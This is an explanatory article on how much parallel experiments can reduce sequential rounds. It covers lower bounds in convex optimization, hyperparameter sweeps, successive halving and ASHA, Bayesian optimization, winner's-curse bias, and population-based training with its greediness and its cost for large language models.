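Convex optimization means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of $d$ variables, or dimensions. An algorithm can query any point to learn the function's height and slope there. The simplest method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step downhill and needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum height. The results below concern non-smooth functions, which can have sharp creases, so the slope at one point may be very different from the slope nearby.

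In 1994, the mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski asked whether querying many points at once would reduce the number of rounds. As *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds* (2021) recounts, he proved that for functions on a $d$-dimensional cube, the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as $d^{1/3}$, even with polynomially many queries per round (at most a fixed power of $d$, such as $d^2$). *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) independently proved a similar bound for ordinary distance. For roughly the first $d^{1/3}$ rounds, no algorithm with polynomially many queries per round can guarantee faster progress than the best method with one query per round. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) raised the limit from $d^{1/3}$ to about $\sqrt{d}$ rounds. With a million dimensions,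 the two limits are 100 and 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The proofs use functions that hide information. Nemirovski's is

$$f(x) = \max_{i = 1, \dots, N} \left( v_i \cdot x - i\gamma \right)$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are random directions at right angles to one another. To get close to the minimum, an algorithm has to move against all of them at once, so it must learn every one. But a query reveals only the term that is largest at the chosen point. The penalty $i\gamma$ makes later terms smaller, so the first direction conceals the second, the second conceals the third, and so on. An algorithm could see a later direction early only by choosing a point that happens to lie far enough along it.

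This almost never happens when there are many dimensions. With a million dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.001 along any hidden direction. The chance that even one of a billion random guesses has a component above 0.01 is less than one in ten trillion. If $\gamma$ is a little larger than the component a lucky guess can have, each round reveals one new direction, however many points the algorithm queries. First-round guesses contain essentially no information about the tenth direction.

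The $d^{1/3}$ limit comes from the penalties. Moving against all $N$ directions lowers the function by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the largest penalty, $N\gamma$, must not exceed this decrease. Since $\gamma$ must be about $1/\sqrt{d}$, $N$ can be at most about $d^{1/3}$. Bubeck and colleagues added a "wall" to the function that hides the directions from nearly all queries far from the center. Near the center, a query that happens to point partly along a hidden direction moves less far along it, so smaller penalties are enough and the function can hide more directions.

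At realistic sizes, the proven guarantee is much weaker than $\sqrt{d}$ suggests. For a million dimensions and a million queries per round, the theorem's constants give a guarantee that covers only about seven rounds at 99 percent probability. The true limit may be higher.

Parallel queries do help when the algorithm has to find the minimum very precisely, but the total number of queries rises enormously. Bubeck and colleagues give a method that takes about $d^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rounds. With a million dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, gradient descent takes about a million rounds of one query each. The parallel method takes about 10,000 rounds but $10^{16}$ queries in total, which is 100 times fewer rounds and ten billion times more queries. They conjectured that no method could use fewer rounds at this level of precision. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization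 with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) lists a lower bound that matches their method's number of rounds up to logarithmic factors.

### What makes the difference

Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, found both extremes within a single class of problems. The functions may have creases and several valleys, but limits apply to how steep they are and how sharply they curve downward. The algorithm looks for a point that is nearly flat. When the function has one variable, an algorithm with $P$ queries per round needs about

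$$1 + \frac{\log(\rho\Delta/\varepsilon^2)}{\log(P+1)}$$

rounds, where $\rho$ limits the downward curvature, $\Delta$ is the height of the starting point above the lowest value, and $\varepsilon$ is the slope that counts as flat. This is the threshold formula again, because the algorithm can divide a line into parts and discard most of them. In sufficiently many dimensions, the number of rounds is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, and polynomially many queries per round do not improve on that. Halving $\varepsilon$ then takes 16 times as many rounds, while on a line with three queries per round it adds about one.

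Parallel experiments save many rounds when researchers can list the candidates in advance and the list is short enough to test. Bandit problems start with such a list, and so does a search over the values of a single setting. A high-dimensional space has too many points to test. For example, a grid with ten values for each of 100 variables has $10^{100}$ points. An algorithm can search such a space only by using earlier results to decide where to look, and in Nemirovski's function those results become visible one at a time.

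The list does not always have to contain every complete solution. Suppose a team wants to select a fixed number of data sources from a long list, and each source adds less the more the team already has. There are far too many possible selections to list, but the individual sources are known from the start. Problems with this property are called submodular maximization. Balkanski and Singer note that algorithms for them can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best in about $\log n$ rounds for $n$ items. Until shortly before, the best methods needed a number of rounds proportional to $n$.

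Much routine work in machine learning resembles the problems with short lists of options. Choosing among 23 datasets, as Wang and colleagues did, or among the 32 combinations of Sengupta's five changes, is a bandit problem with expensive trials. Finding the highest learning rate at which training stays stable is a threshold search. A team with enough machines can expect to finish such tasks in a few rounds, although it will need more if results are noisy or the differences between options are small.

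Work in which one finding makes the next possible, like the three linked changes to the image model in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, is closer to Nemirovski's function. The resemblance is only partial, because researchers have theories and published results that point toward later steps, whereas Nemirovski chose the hidden directions so that no such clues exist.

Training a network is an optimization problem with up to billions of variables, but the lower bounds do not apply to it directly. A neural network's loss is not convex, and nobody designed it to hide information. It is also a sum over many training examples, and Balkanski and Singer point out that parallel machines can help with such sums by computing the slopes of different parts at the same time.

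No theorem gives the minimum number of rounds for machine-learning research as a whole. In every result above, the possible experiments and what each can reveal are fixed before the first round. In research, a surprising result can suggest an experiment nobody had listed or show that the team was measuring the wrong thing. The lower bounds also describe worst-case functions. The most favorable bandit results allow batches of any size, and the last batch in the three-batch example has more than 800,000 trials. A team with 24 machines would have to run that batch as tens of thousands of successive groups, even though it would have no decisions to make between groups.

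## Hyperparameter sweeps and early stopping

A hyperparameter sweep is a batch of training runs that differ only in their settings. No run uses another's result, so a team can start them all at once. How much the team learns from the sweep depends on which settings it tries and how long it trains each model before stopping the run.

### Grid, random and factorial designs

A grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Three values for each of two settings require nine runs, and four values for each of seven settings require 16,384. A random search draws the settings for each run at random from chosen ranges, so the team can do any number of runs.

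Random search usually does better than grid search because most settings hardly matter. Suppose only one of two settings affects the result. A nine-run grid tries three values of that setting, three times each, while nine random runs try nine. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared the two methods on small neural networks with seven settings and eight image datasets. Random searches of eight runs did as well as or better than earlier grid searches that averaged 100 runs. On any one dataset, only one to four of the settings had much effect. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between datasets, so no small grid would have suited them all.

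If good settings fill a fraction $v$ of the search space, the chance that at least one of $T$ random runs finds them is

$$1 - (1 - v)^T$$

A round of 59 random runs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the best 5 percent of the search space, however many hyperparameters there are. This is less useful when good combinations make up much less than 5 percent of the space. Bergstra and Bengio tried random search on deep belief networks, an older type of model, with 32 hyperparameters. It matched an expert's mix of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets, beat it on one, and did worse on two. The expert could use earlier results to choose later runs, which isn't possible when all the runs are chosen at once.

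Researchers who want to know what each change contributes use a factorial design. In its simplest form, every change is either off or on, and they run all the combinations. Here is an invented example with two changes:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.00 |
| Change A | 3.02 |
| Change B | 3.01 |
| Changes A and B | 2.92 |

A team that tests one change at a time would reject both, because each makes the model worse by itself. The fourth run shows that they work well together. The interaction is the effect of A with B present, minus the effect of A without B:

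$$(2.92 - 3.01) - (3.02 - 3.00) = -0.11$$

Factorial designs also use each run to measure every change. Four changes have 16 combinations, and for each change, eight runs include it and eight do not. A team changing one thing at a time would need eight runs of the baseline and eight of each variant, or 40 in all, to measure the four effects as precisely. But every added change doubles the number of combinations. Ten changes have 1,024, so researchers often run a balanced fraction of them, as Sengupta did with 16 of 32.

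*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) used a full design to find out why maximal update parametrization (µP) works. µP is a popular set of rules for adjusting learning rates and starting values as a network gets wider, so that the best learning rate for a narrow network is still about right for a wide one. It differs from standard practice in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations. They found that almost all of the benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Standard practice with that one change worked about as well as µP, and µP became unstable without it.

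### Successive halving

Many settings in a sweep are bad, and this is often clear long before the run ends. Successive halving trains every model briefly, keeps the best fraction $1/\eta$, trains those until they have had $\eta$ times as much training, and repeats this until the remaining models have trained for the full length. $\eta$ is often 3 or 4, even though "halving" suggests 2.

The table follows 81 settings with $\eta = 3$. One unit of compute trains one model for 1/81 of a full run.

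| Models left | Each trained to | New compute | Time on 81 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 | 54 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 54 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 18 |
| 1 | 81 | 54 | 54 |
| **Total** | | **297** | **81** |

Training all 81 models fully would take 6,561 units, 22 times as many as the search uses. The saving depends partly on checkpoints, because a team that restarted the survivors from scratch in each round would need 405 units. The five rounds together take no longer than one full run, since the winner trains from beginning to end without a break.

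The 81 machines are mostly idle after the first stage. The search would take 93 time units with nine machines, only 15 percent longer than with 81, and 297 with one machine.

These figures assume that all runs are equally fast. In practice, each stage has to wait for its slowest run, and a crashed machine can hold up the whole search. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduced an asynchronous version, ASHA, that avoids this wait. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA looks for a model that it has not yet promoted and that ranks in the top $1/\eta$ of those that have finished the same stage so far, checking the highest stage first. If it finds one, it trains that model to the next stage. Otherwise, it starts a new random setting at the first stage. With $\eta = 3$, the best of the first three models to finish can move up immediately,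 even if dozens of others are still running.

Some of these promotions turn out to be mistakes once the other results arrive. With $n$ settings in the first stage, roughly $\sqrt{n}$ models are promoted by mistake, so the proportion falls as $n$ grows, from about 11% (9 of 81) to 1% (100 of 10,000).

In a test on image classifiers, ASHA found a good setting about ten times as fast with 25 machines as with one. The speedup was limited because one machine needed to try only a few hundred settings. On a harder task, 25 machines cut the time from about 700 minutes to under 25 minutes. Training times on that task varied widely, with an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 27. ASHA did much better there than the version that waits for every run.

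The largest test used 500 machines to tune recurrent language models. ASHA found good settings in about the time of one full training run and reached a set level of performance about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's tuning service. The comparison favors ASHA somewhat, because Vizier ran without its early-stopping rule, which had a bug at the time.

### Slow starters

Early stopping fails when the run that would have finished best looks bad at first. This can easily happen with learning rates. A model makes more progress if the rate stays high early on, but its loss drops once the rate comes down. A run still at a high rate can therefore look worse than one that has already lowered its rate, even if it would finish with a lower loss.

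In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) tested 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate and picked the best for each of five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one, so a search that kept only the leader at each stage would have missed the best long schedule. The falling learning rate is also why optimizers could change rank during training in the tests by Wen and colleagues.

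Giving each short run its own complete schedule creates a different error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the training length. By that rule, a team that picks the best rate from runs 1/81 as long as the full run would choose one about nine times too high, unless it corrects for the difference in length.

A team can also wait longer before the first cut. If it trains all 81 models to nine units before dropping any, then takes 27 of them to 27 units and nine to the full 81, the search uses 1,701 units. That is almost six times as many as the original schedule uses, but only about a quarter of what training every model fully would take. In the tests by Li, Jamieson and colleagues, cutting early generally worked best, so slow starters do not seem to have been a serious problem there.

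### Letting earlier results guide the next batch

A random search never uses its results to choose new settings. Bayesian optimization does. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model gives a predicted loss and a margin of uncertainty for every untested setting. The program then chooses the setting with the highest *expected improvement*:

$$\mathrm{EI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; L_{\text{best}} - L)\right]$$

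Here $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss so far and $L$ is the unknown loss of the new setting. Suppose the lowest loss is 3.00. The model predicts 2.99 for setting A with almost no uncertainty, and 3.01 for setting B with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected improvement is 0.010 for A and 0.015 for B, so B runs next even though its loss will probably be higher than A's. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* introduced two methods that use this criterion, and they did better than random search on deep belief networks.

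With 25 free machines, the program has to choose 25 settings before it sees any of their results. If it applied the rule 25 times to the same data, it would choose the same setting every time. In a common solution, the "constant liar", the program assumes that the first run has already returned some fixed score, updates the model, chooses the second setting, and repeats this until the batch is full. The batch then covers different settings, but every choice after the first depends partly on made-up scores. ASAP, the system by Guo and colleagues, uses a predicted score instead of a fixed one and checks it later.

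A program that runs 100 trials one at a time can update its model with a new result before each choice after the first. If it runs them in four batches of 25, it can update the model only three times between batches, but the search takes as long as four runs instead of 100. Li, Jamieson and colleagues expect the parallel version to choose worse settings for this reason, but their tests suggest that choosing better settings matters less than keeping the machines busy. In a search for image-network designs on 16 machines, successive halving with random choices ended with an average error of 3.42 percent. Adding Bayesian optimization lowered the error to 3.36 percent, and ASHA with random choices reached 3.24 percent. They repeated each search only four times, so these small differences are weak evidence.

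Learning from earlier results matters more when many settings interact. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave each part of a language model its own learning rate and other settings. Training failed abruptly beyond certain limits, and the limit for one part depended on the settings for the others. Random search did poorly because its ranges either produced mostly failed runs or left out the best settings, and standard Bayesian optimization often failed too. A local search worked better. It tries small random changes to the best settings so far and continues from any improvement, so it needs many successive rounds.

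### Sweeps for large language models

Developers can typically train their largest models only once, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out, so they have to tune on smaller ones. One approach is to find the best settings for many small models and fit a formula to them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this with 3,700 language models and nearly a million GPU-hours, about 14 times what Hugging Face spent on test runs for SmolLM3's pretraining. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, they give the best learning rate and batch size (the number of tokens per training step) as

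$$\eta = 1.79\, N^{-0.713} D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\, D^{0.571}$$

The formulas were tested against a sweep of 120 models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, using different combinations of learning rate and batch size. The formulas recommend a learning rate of about 0.0016 and batches of 1.1 million tokens. These settings came within 0.09 percent of the lowest loss among the 120 models. Loss changes little near the best settings, so small errors in the recommended values raise it only slightly. Another team can use the formulas without repeating the sweep, which removes a round of experiments from its project.

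Such formulas may not carry over to a different training setup. In the *Predictable Scale* formula, ten times as much text doubles the best learning rate. In the formula that Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, it cuts the best rate by more than half. This may be partly because they kept the batch size fixed, while in *Predictable Scale* it grows with the amount of text, and larger batches allow higher learning rates. Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because the scaling rule used by Mlodozeniec and colleagues accounts for it and still predicts a fall of about 40 percent. The studies also lowered the learning rate differently during training.

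The other approach is to tune one small model and use rules such as µP to transfer its settings to a large one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned a model with 50 million parameters and transferred the settings to training runs with about 600 times as much compute. At that scale, training was 1.32 times as fast with separate settings for each part of the model as with shared settings. The speedup was 2.3 times in the small model, so much of the advantage disappeared with scale.

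Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula gave better benchmark results at both sizes. They also found almost no benefit from separate learning rates for different parts of the model, which seems to conflict with the results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. But Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search that started from a good shared rate, which can miss improvements that require changing several rates at once.

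The ranking of methods can also change with scale. Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers by adjusting one setting at a time until nothing improved. The fastest were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon, one of the fastest, was the best with moderate amounts of training text, but two others overtook it with much more. Careful tuning mattered more than the choice of optimizer, since changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training twice as fast.

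*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reached a different ranking. That study did most of its tuning on models with 124 million parameters and readjusted only a few settings, including the learning rate, for larger ones. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the study's smaller batches. At larger scales, they also point to its learning rates, which were well below the best they found for models of similar size.

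### Architecture and tuning in 10,000 experiments

A sweep can only improve the architecture it starts with. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, estimated how much results vary with architecture and how much with tuning. Two AI agents chose 10,469 experiments over 27 days, using up to 16 GPUs, to find a model that recognizes collisions in dashcam videos. Li grouped 838 of the later experiments by architecture, meaning the pretrained network that processes the video and the encoder that combines its output over time. Differences between architectures accounted for 94 percent of the variance in scores. The other 6 percent was among experiments with the same architecture and came mostly from tuning.

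The 94 percent figure depends heavily on which experiments the agents ran. When Li took ten experiments from each group, the share fell to 50 percent. Some very poor architectures, which nobody would spend long tuning, also raise the figure. Among experiments that used the best video network, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 percent of the variance. Tuning was still useful among the strongest experiments. Automatic sweeps made up 7.6 percent of all experiments but 13 percent of the best 100.

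On a second collision dataset, Li ran 31 randomly chosen configurations. The video network explained 33 percent of the variance, the encoder 16 percent, and the interaction between them 27 percent. These shares are rough with so few runs, but an interaction that large means a team could miss the best pair by choosing the video network and the encoder one at a time. A different video network performed best on this dataset than on the first, so the first result would have been a poor guide.

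The agents scored 0.985 after 50 experiments, compared with 0.965 for random search. But this count began after the last software fix, when the agents already had more than 7,000 earlier results to learn from. Many of those results were faulty. Three bugs affected about 8,975 experiments before people found them, and one made the software ignore the agents' choice of loss function. In a large parallel search, one bug can spoil thousands of runs before anyone notices.

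### Why the best result looks better than it is

Because training results are noisy, the best of many runs has usually been lucky. If all the settings are equally good and the noise follows a normal distribution, the best run's expected lead depends only on the number of runs.

| Runs | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

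Noise will make the top-scoring of 100 equally good settings look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. In a comparison of just two settings, a lead that large would be convincing. If a team widens its sweep without reducing the noise, its top score will look more impressive even if the settings are no better.

When the settings really differ, part of the lead is real. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true quality, $e$ that of the noise, and $\kappa_K$ the figure in the table for $K$ runs. If the errors are independent, a formula in Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, gives the average overstatement as

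$$\kappa_K \,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

If the true differences between settings are as large as the noise, half of the winner's lead over the average setting is luck. If the differences are three times as large as the noise, luck accounts for a tenth of the lead.

The bias matters less if the team only wants to choose a setting. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option. If the tests were equally noisy for every setting, the one with the best score is still the best choice. But a team that wants to know how large the gain is, or whether the winner beats the current baseline, needs new measurements.

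After a sweep of 100 runs, for example, the team could train each of the best five settings four more times from new random starting values and ignore the original scores. This takes 20 more runs and one more round. Reporting the highest of the five new averages still leaves a smaller bias, about 0.6 standard deviations of a single run if the five settings are equally good. When much of the noise comes from a small set of test questions, new training runs are not enough, and the team also needs test questions it didn't use to select the settings.

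Hu and Tang measured this second kind of error in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models reused the same 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points. They also tried choosing each new version with half of the questions and confirming it with the other half. Over whole runs, this did not produce better instructions than keeping the highest scorer.

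## Population-based training

Successive halving stops weak runs and leaves their machines idle. Population-based training (PBT) uses those machines to continue copies of the strongest runs with slightly different settings. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A typical version works like this:

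1. Start N models with random parameters and different settings.
2. Train all of them for a fixed number of steps.
3. Score each model on data held back from training.
4. Replace each model in the bottom 20 percent with a copy of a random model from the top 20 percent, including its parameters and settings.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
6. Repeat from step 2 until training ends, then keep the model with the best score.

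The models do not have to wait for one another. Whenever one finishes its steps, the program can compare its score with the others' latest scores.

Here is an invented example with four models and two intervals. The only setting is the learning rate, and the program replaces only the worst model.

| Model | First learning rate | Score | What happens | Second learning rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
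| A | 0.001 | 52 | Continues | 0.001 | 60 |
| B | 0.002 | 58 | Continues | 0.002 | 63 |
| C | 0.004 | 41 | Becomes a copy of B | 0.0016 | 66 |
| D | 0.0005 | 47 | Continues | 0.0005 | 55 |

C has the lowest score after the first interval, so it copies B's parameters and continues at 0.8 times B's learning rate. It finishes the second interval in first place, and D is now last. If training continued, D would copy C's parameters and train at a learning rate of 0.00128 or 0.00192. C's parameters have trained at 0.002 and then at 0.0016, a schedule that none of the four models started with.

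Finding this schedule with complete runs would take at least two rounds, one to choose the first rate and one to test a change halfway through. The saving grows with the number of intervals. In one test, Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models for 400,000 steps and compared them every 2,000 steps, which gave 200 chances to change the settings. Tuning 200 parts of a schedule one after another with complete runs would take 200 full-length rounds. PBT also goes through 200 rounds, but each takes 1/200 of a run because the models continue from checkpoints. The whole search takes about as long as training one model, and with 32 models it uses about 32 times the compute.

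PBT cannot shorten that one run, because the winning parameters still have to go through all 400,000 steps in order, and frequent scoring may add some time. The short rounds are also less informative than complete runs, because they show how a setting affects the score at the end of an interval but not at the end of training.

### Early results

The original tests covered games, translation and image generation.

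| Task | Models | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels in a 3D game world | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score 6.45 | 6.89 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and the Inception score rates the quality and variety of generated images. In the games, the baseline was a random search with the same number of models, so the gains did not come from extra compute. The translation result best shows how much serial work PBT can replace, because the baseline's settings came from extensive manual tuning and Bayesian optimization, and PBT did slightly better in the time of one run.

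Copying parameters and settings together worked better than copying either alone. Using PBT's final settings unchanged for a whole run also gave worse results, so changing the settings during training was useful in itself. Populations of ten or fewer models gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) gives a higher requirement of upwards of 64.

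DeepMind then used PBT to train agents for Capture the Flag, a team game played in the 3D shooter Quake III. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe a population of 30 agents that learned by playing with and against one another. PBT adjusted the agents' training settings and how much reward each agent received for events such as capturing a flag. On maps new to both sides, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. Two professional game testers won only a quarter of their games against a fixed pair of agents, even after 12 hours of practice. The agents also had a new kind of memory, and the population supplied varied opponents, so PBT's tuning accounts for only part of this success. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026),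 in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, list DeepMind's 2019 system, which played StarCraft II at grandmaster level, as a second success in games.

The self-driving car company Waymo applied PBT to a network that detects pedestrians and cyclists. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) reports that the network produced 24 percent fewer false detections than a hand-tuned one while finding over 99 percent of pedestrians. PBT needed half the compute of a parallel random search, but it required a new score for every model every 15 minutes, so Waymo spread the scoring over hundreds of machines.

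### Greed

PBT greedily copies whichever model scores best now, even when another would have scored better at the end. As with early stopping, the learning rate is the clearest case, because lowering it improves the score immediately. Models that happen to lower their rates too early score better in the next comparison, and their copies take over the population. A model with a higher rate is likely to be replaced before it can catch up.

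Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured how much accuracy is lost by lowering the learning rate too early on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Populations of 50 models lowered the rate almost from the start, and new models trained on the schedules they found reached 71.7 percent accuracy. A well-known hand-designed schedule, which first cuts the rate after 30 passes through the data, reached 76.6 percent. The test of that schedule also used 50 models, each with a different overall level for the rate.

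Greedy selection also affects the parameters. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained programs to control simulated robots. A humanoid robot can earn a fairly high reward by running on one leg, and trying to learn a better gait would lower its reward for a while. Once population-based training has copied the one-legged runner several times, few models are left that might find a better gait. In some tests, population-based training did worse than training 32 models without copying, even when all 32 kept the same fixed settings.

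The delay before greed shows can be long. The table gives rewards for two of their five robots, with 32 models per method.

| Robot and training steps | Random search | PBT | PBT with several intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 50 million | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 |
| Humanoid, 1 billion | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Walker2D, 50 million | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 |
| Walker2D, 1 billion | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

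On Walker2D, ordinary PBT was ahead of random search after 50 million steps but hardly improved over the next 950 million. By a billion steps, it was behind random search on four of the five robots. A team that judged PBT by a short trial could easily choose it for a long run where it does worse than random search, which involves no copying.

### Attempts to make PBT less greedy

The simplest remedy is a larger population, since more of the models that improve slowly at first survive. Waymo also divided its models into groups that competed only internally, and tried favoring models that differed from the rest.

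The last column of the table shows the method of Doulazmi and colleagues, which divides the 32 models into four groups and compares the models in each group every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group. The longer intervals give models that start slowly time to improve. If a model in a slower group beats a weak model in a faster group, the faster group copies the better model's parameters and settings. If the better model is in the faster group, the slower group copies only its parameters, because settings that work well over a short interval may be harmful over a long one. This method beat both PBT and random search on all five robots, at both training lengths.

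Dalibard and Jaderberg's FIRE PBT tries to predict late success from the speed of improvement. One group of models competes on current scores, as in ordinary PBT. To judge a model in another group, the program makes a test copy, trains it with the first group's settings, and measures how fast it improves. A model that has kept a high learning rate may have a mediocre score, but its test copy improves quickly once the rate drops, so the program keeps the model. When a test copy overtakes the model it is compared with, the test copy's parameters move into the first group.

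FIRE PBT fixed the ImageNet problem. Its schedules gave 76.5 percent accuracy with a population of 50 models and 76.0 percent with 22. But the population of 50 used about 200 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with about four for a single run. A team can get the same accuracy from the hand-designed schedule if it already knows it, so the extra computing makes more sense on a new problem with no known good schedule. Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because there was no public code and the paper omitted details they needed.

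*Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) introduces PB2, which mainly addresses another weakness, the random changes in step 5. PB2 fits a statistical model to the improvement in every past interval and chooses new settings with a high predicted gain or high uncertainty. To give each copy different settings, it lowers the uncertainty around the settings it has just assigned. Unlike the constant liar method for Bayesian optimization, this requires no made-up scores, because the uncertainty depends on which settings the program has tried, not on their results.

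PB2 helps most in small populations. With four models, PBT did worse than random search on three of four control tasks, while PB2 beat random search on all four. In a test where many models started with very inefficient batch sizes, PB2 reached a median reward of 203 and PBT reached −12. With 16 models and ordinary starting ranges, both solved that task, although PB2 learned faster. However, choosing better settings does not make the method less greedy. In the billion-step tests by Doulazmi and colleagues, PB2 also fell behind random search, though they used more models than PB2 was designed for.

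The best interval between comparisons varies by task. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) found that versions of PBT did best on one simulated robot with intervals of 10 to 33 percent of the training run, and on another with 1 to 3 percent. Trying several intervals multiplies the compute again. The paper's method starts with intervals of 1 percent. When progress stalls, it doubles the interval and restarts half of the models from shrunken parameters with added noise, and the other half from random parameters.

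Chebykin and colleagues compared this method with five earlier versions on eight image and robot tasks, using populations of eight. It beat four of them even when those versions had four times the compute to find their best interval. The fifth, from *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022), scored slightly higher with that advantage, but the difference was not statistically significant. FIRE PBT came last, probably because eight models are too few to divide into groups. The new method also beat random search and ASHA, the asynchronous form of successive halving, on the same budget. The researchers did not test transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

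### Reinforcement learning for language models

PBT is popular in reinforcement learning for games and robots, but Xu and colleagues report that it has seen little use in the post-training of language models. Their November 2026 study is one of the first systematic tests. They compared a population of eight small language models with eight independent runs, using puzzles and other tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. On most tasks, each model used four GPUs for 66 hours, or 2,112 GPU-hours for all eight.

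They had to adapt the method in two ways. Some settings, such as the number of attempts at each puzzle, make training much slower, so the program compares models that have used the same amount of computing time. The scores are also noisy, so the program replaces a model only if it is in the bottom quarter and far behind the leader. It keeps models that are less far behind but changes their settings.

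The table shows accuracy on the puzzles near the end of training. The last column is for the model that did best on a separate set of validation puzzles.

| Starting settings | Method | Average of eight models | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Tuned by hand | PBT | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Poor | Independent runs | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Poor | PBT | 76.4% | 76.7% |

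With well-tuned settings, a team that needs only one model gains almost nothing from PBT here, because the best of eight independent runs was just as good. The gaps were larger on the other three sets of tasks. With poor settings, the independent runs improved at first and then got much worse, while the PBT population kept improving.

The tuned settings came from several trial runs, one after another. Population-based training (PBT) started from poor settings and, in the time of one run, came within 1.4 percentage points of the best model with tuned settings. In this case, at least, it replaced most of that sequential tuning. However, the poor settings were within the ranges PBT could search, and each result comes from a single population.

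Most of the recovery came from copying. When Xu and colleagues kept all the settings fixed, the population still averaged 70.1 percent from the poor start, because models that were getting worse could continue from the parameters of better ones. In another test, they combined the population's final settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These did better than models with the original settings but worse than PBT.

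*PopuLoRA* (2026) trains populations of "teacher" and "student" language models together on reasoning problems, so the models have different roles instead of competing at the same task.

### The cost for very large models

The main obstacle is that every model in the population needs its own full set of machines. SmolLM3's 30-day main run on 384 GPUs took about 276,000 GPU-hours. A population of 20 such models would need 7,680 GPUs and 5.5 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cost would rise from about $700,000 to almost $14 million. Each replacement also discards the removed model's training, except for the information it provided about that model's settings.

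Copying a model takes longer as models grow. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, and the copy needs these too if it is to continue training smoothly. If each number takes four bytes, a model with a trillion parameters has 12 terabytes to copy. That takes two minutes at 100 gigabytes per second and 20 minutes at 10 gigabytes per second, which is a more likely speed between distant data centers. In a 30-day run with 200 intervals, the models train for 3.6 hours between comparisons, so the slower copy would add about 9 percent to each interval. Halving the interval would double that percentage. If all the models have to wait for the copy, training stops across the whole population.

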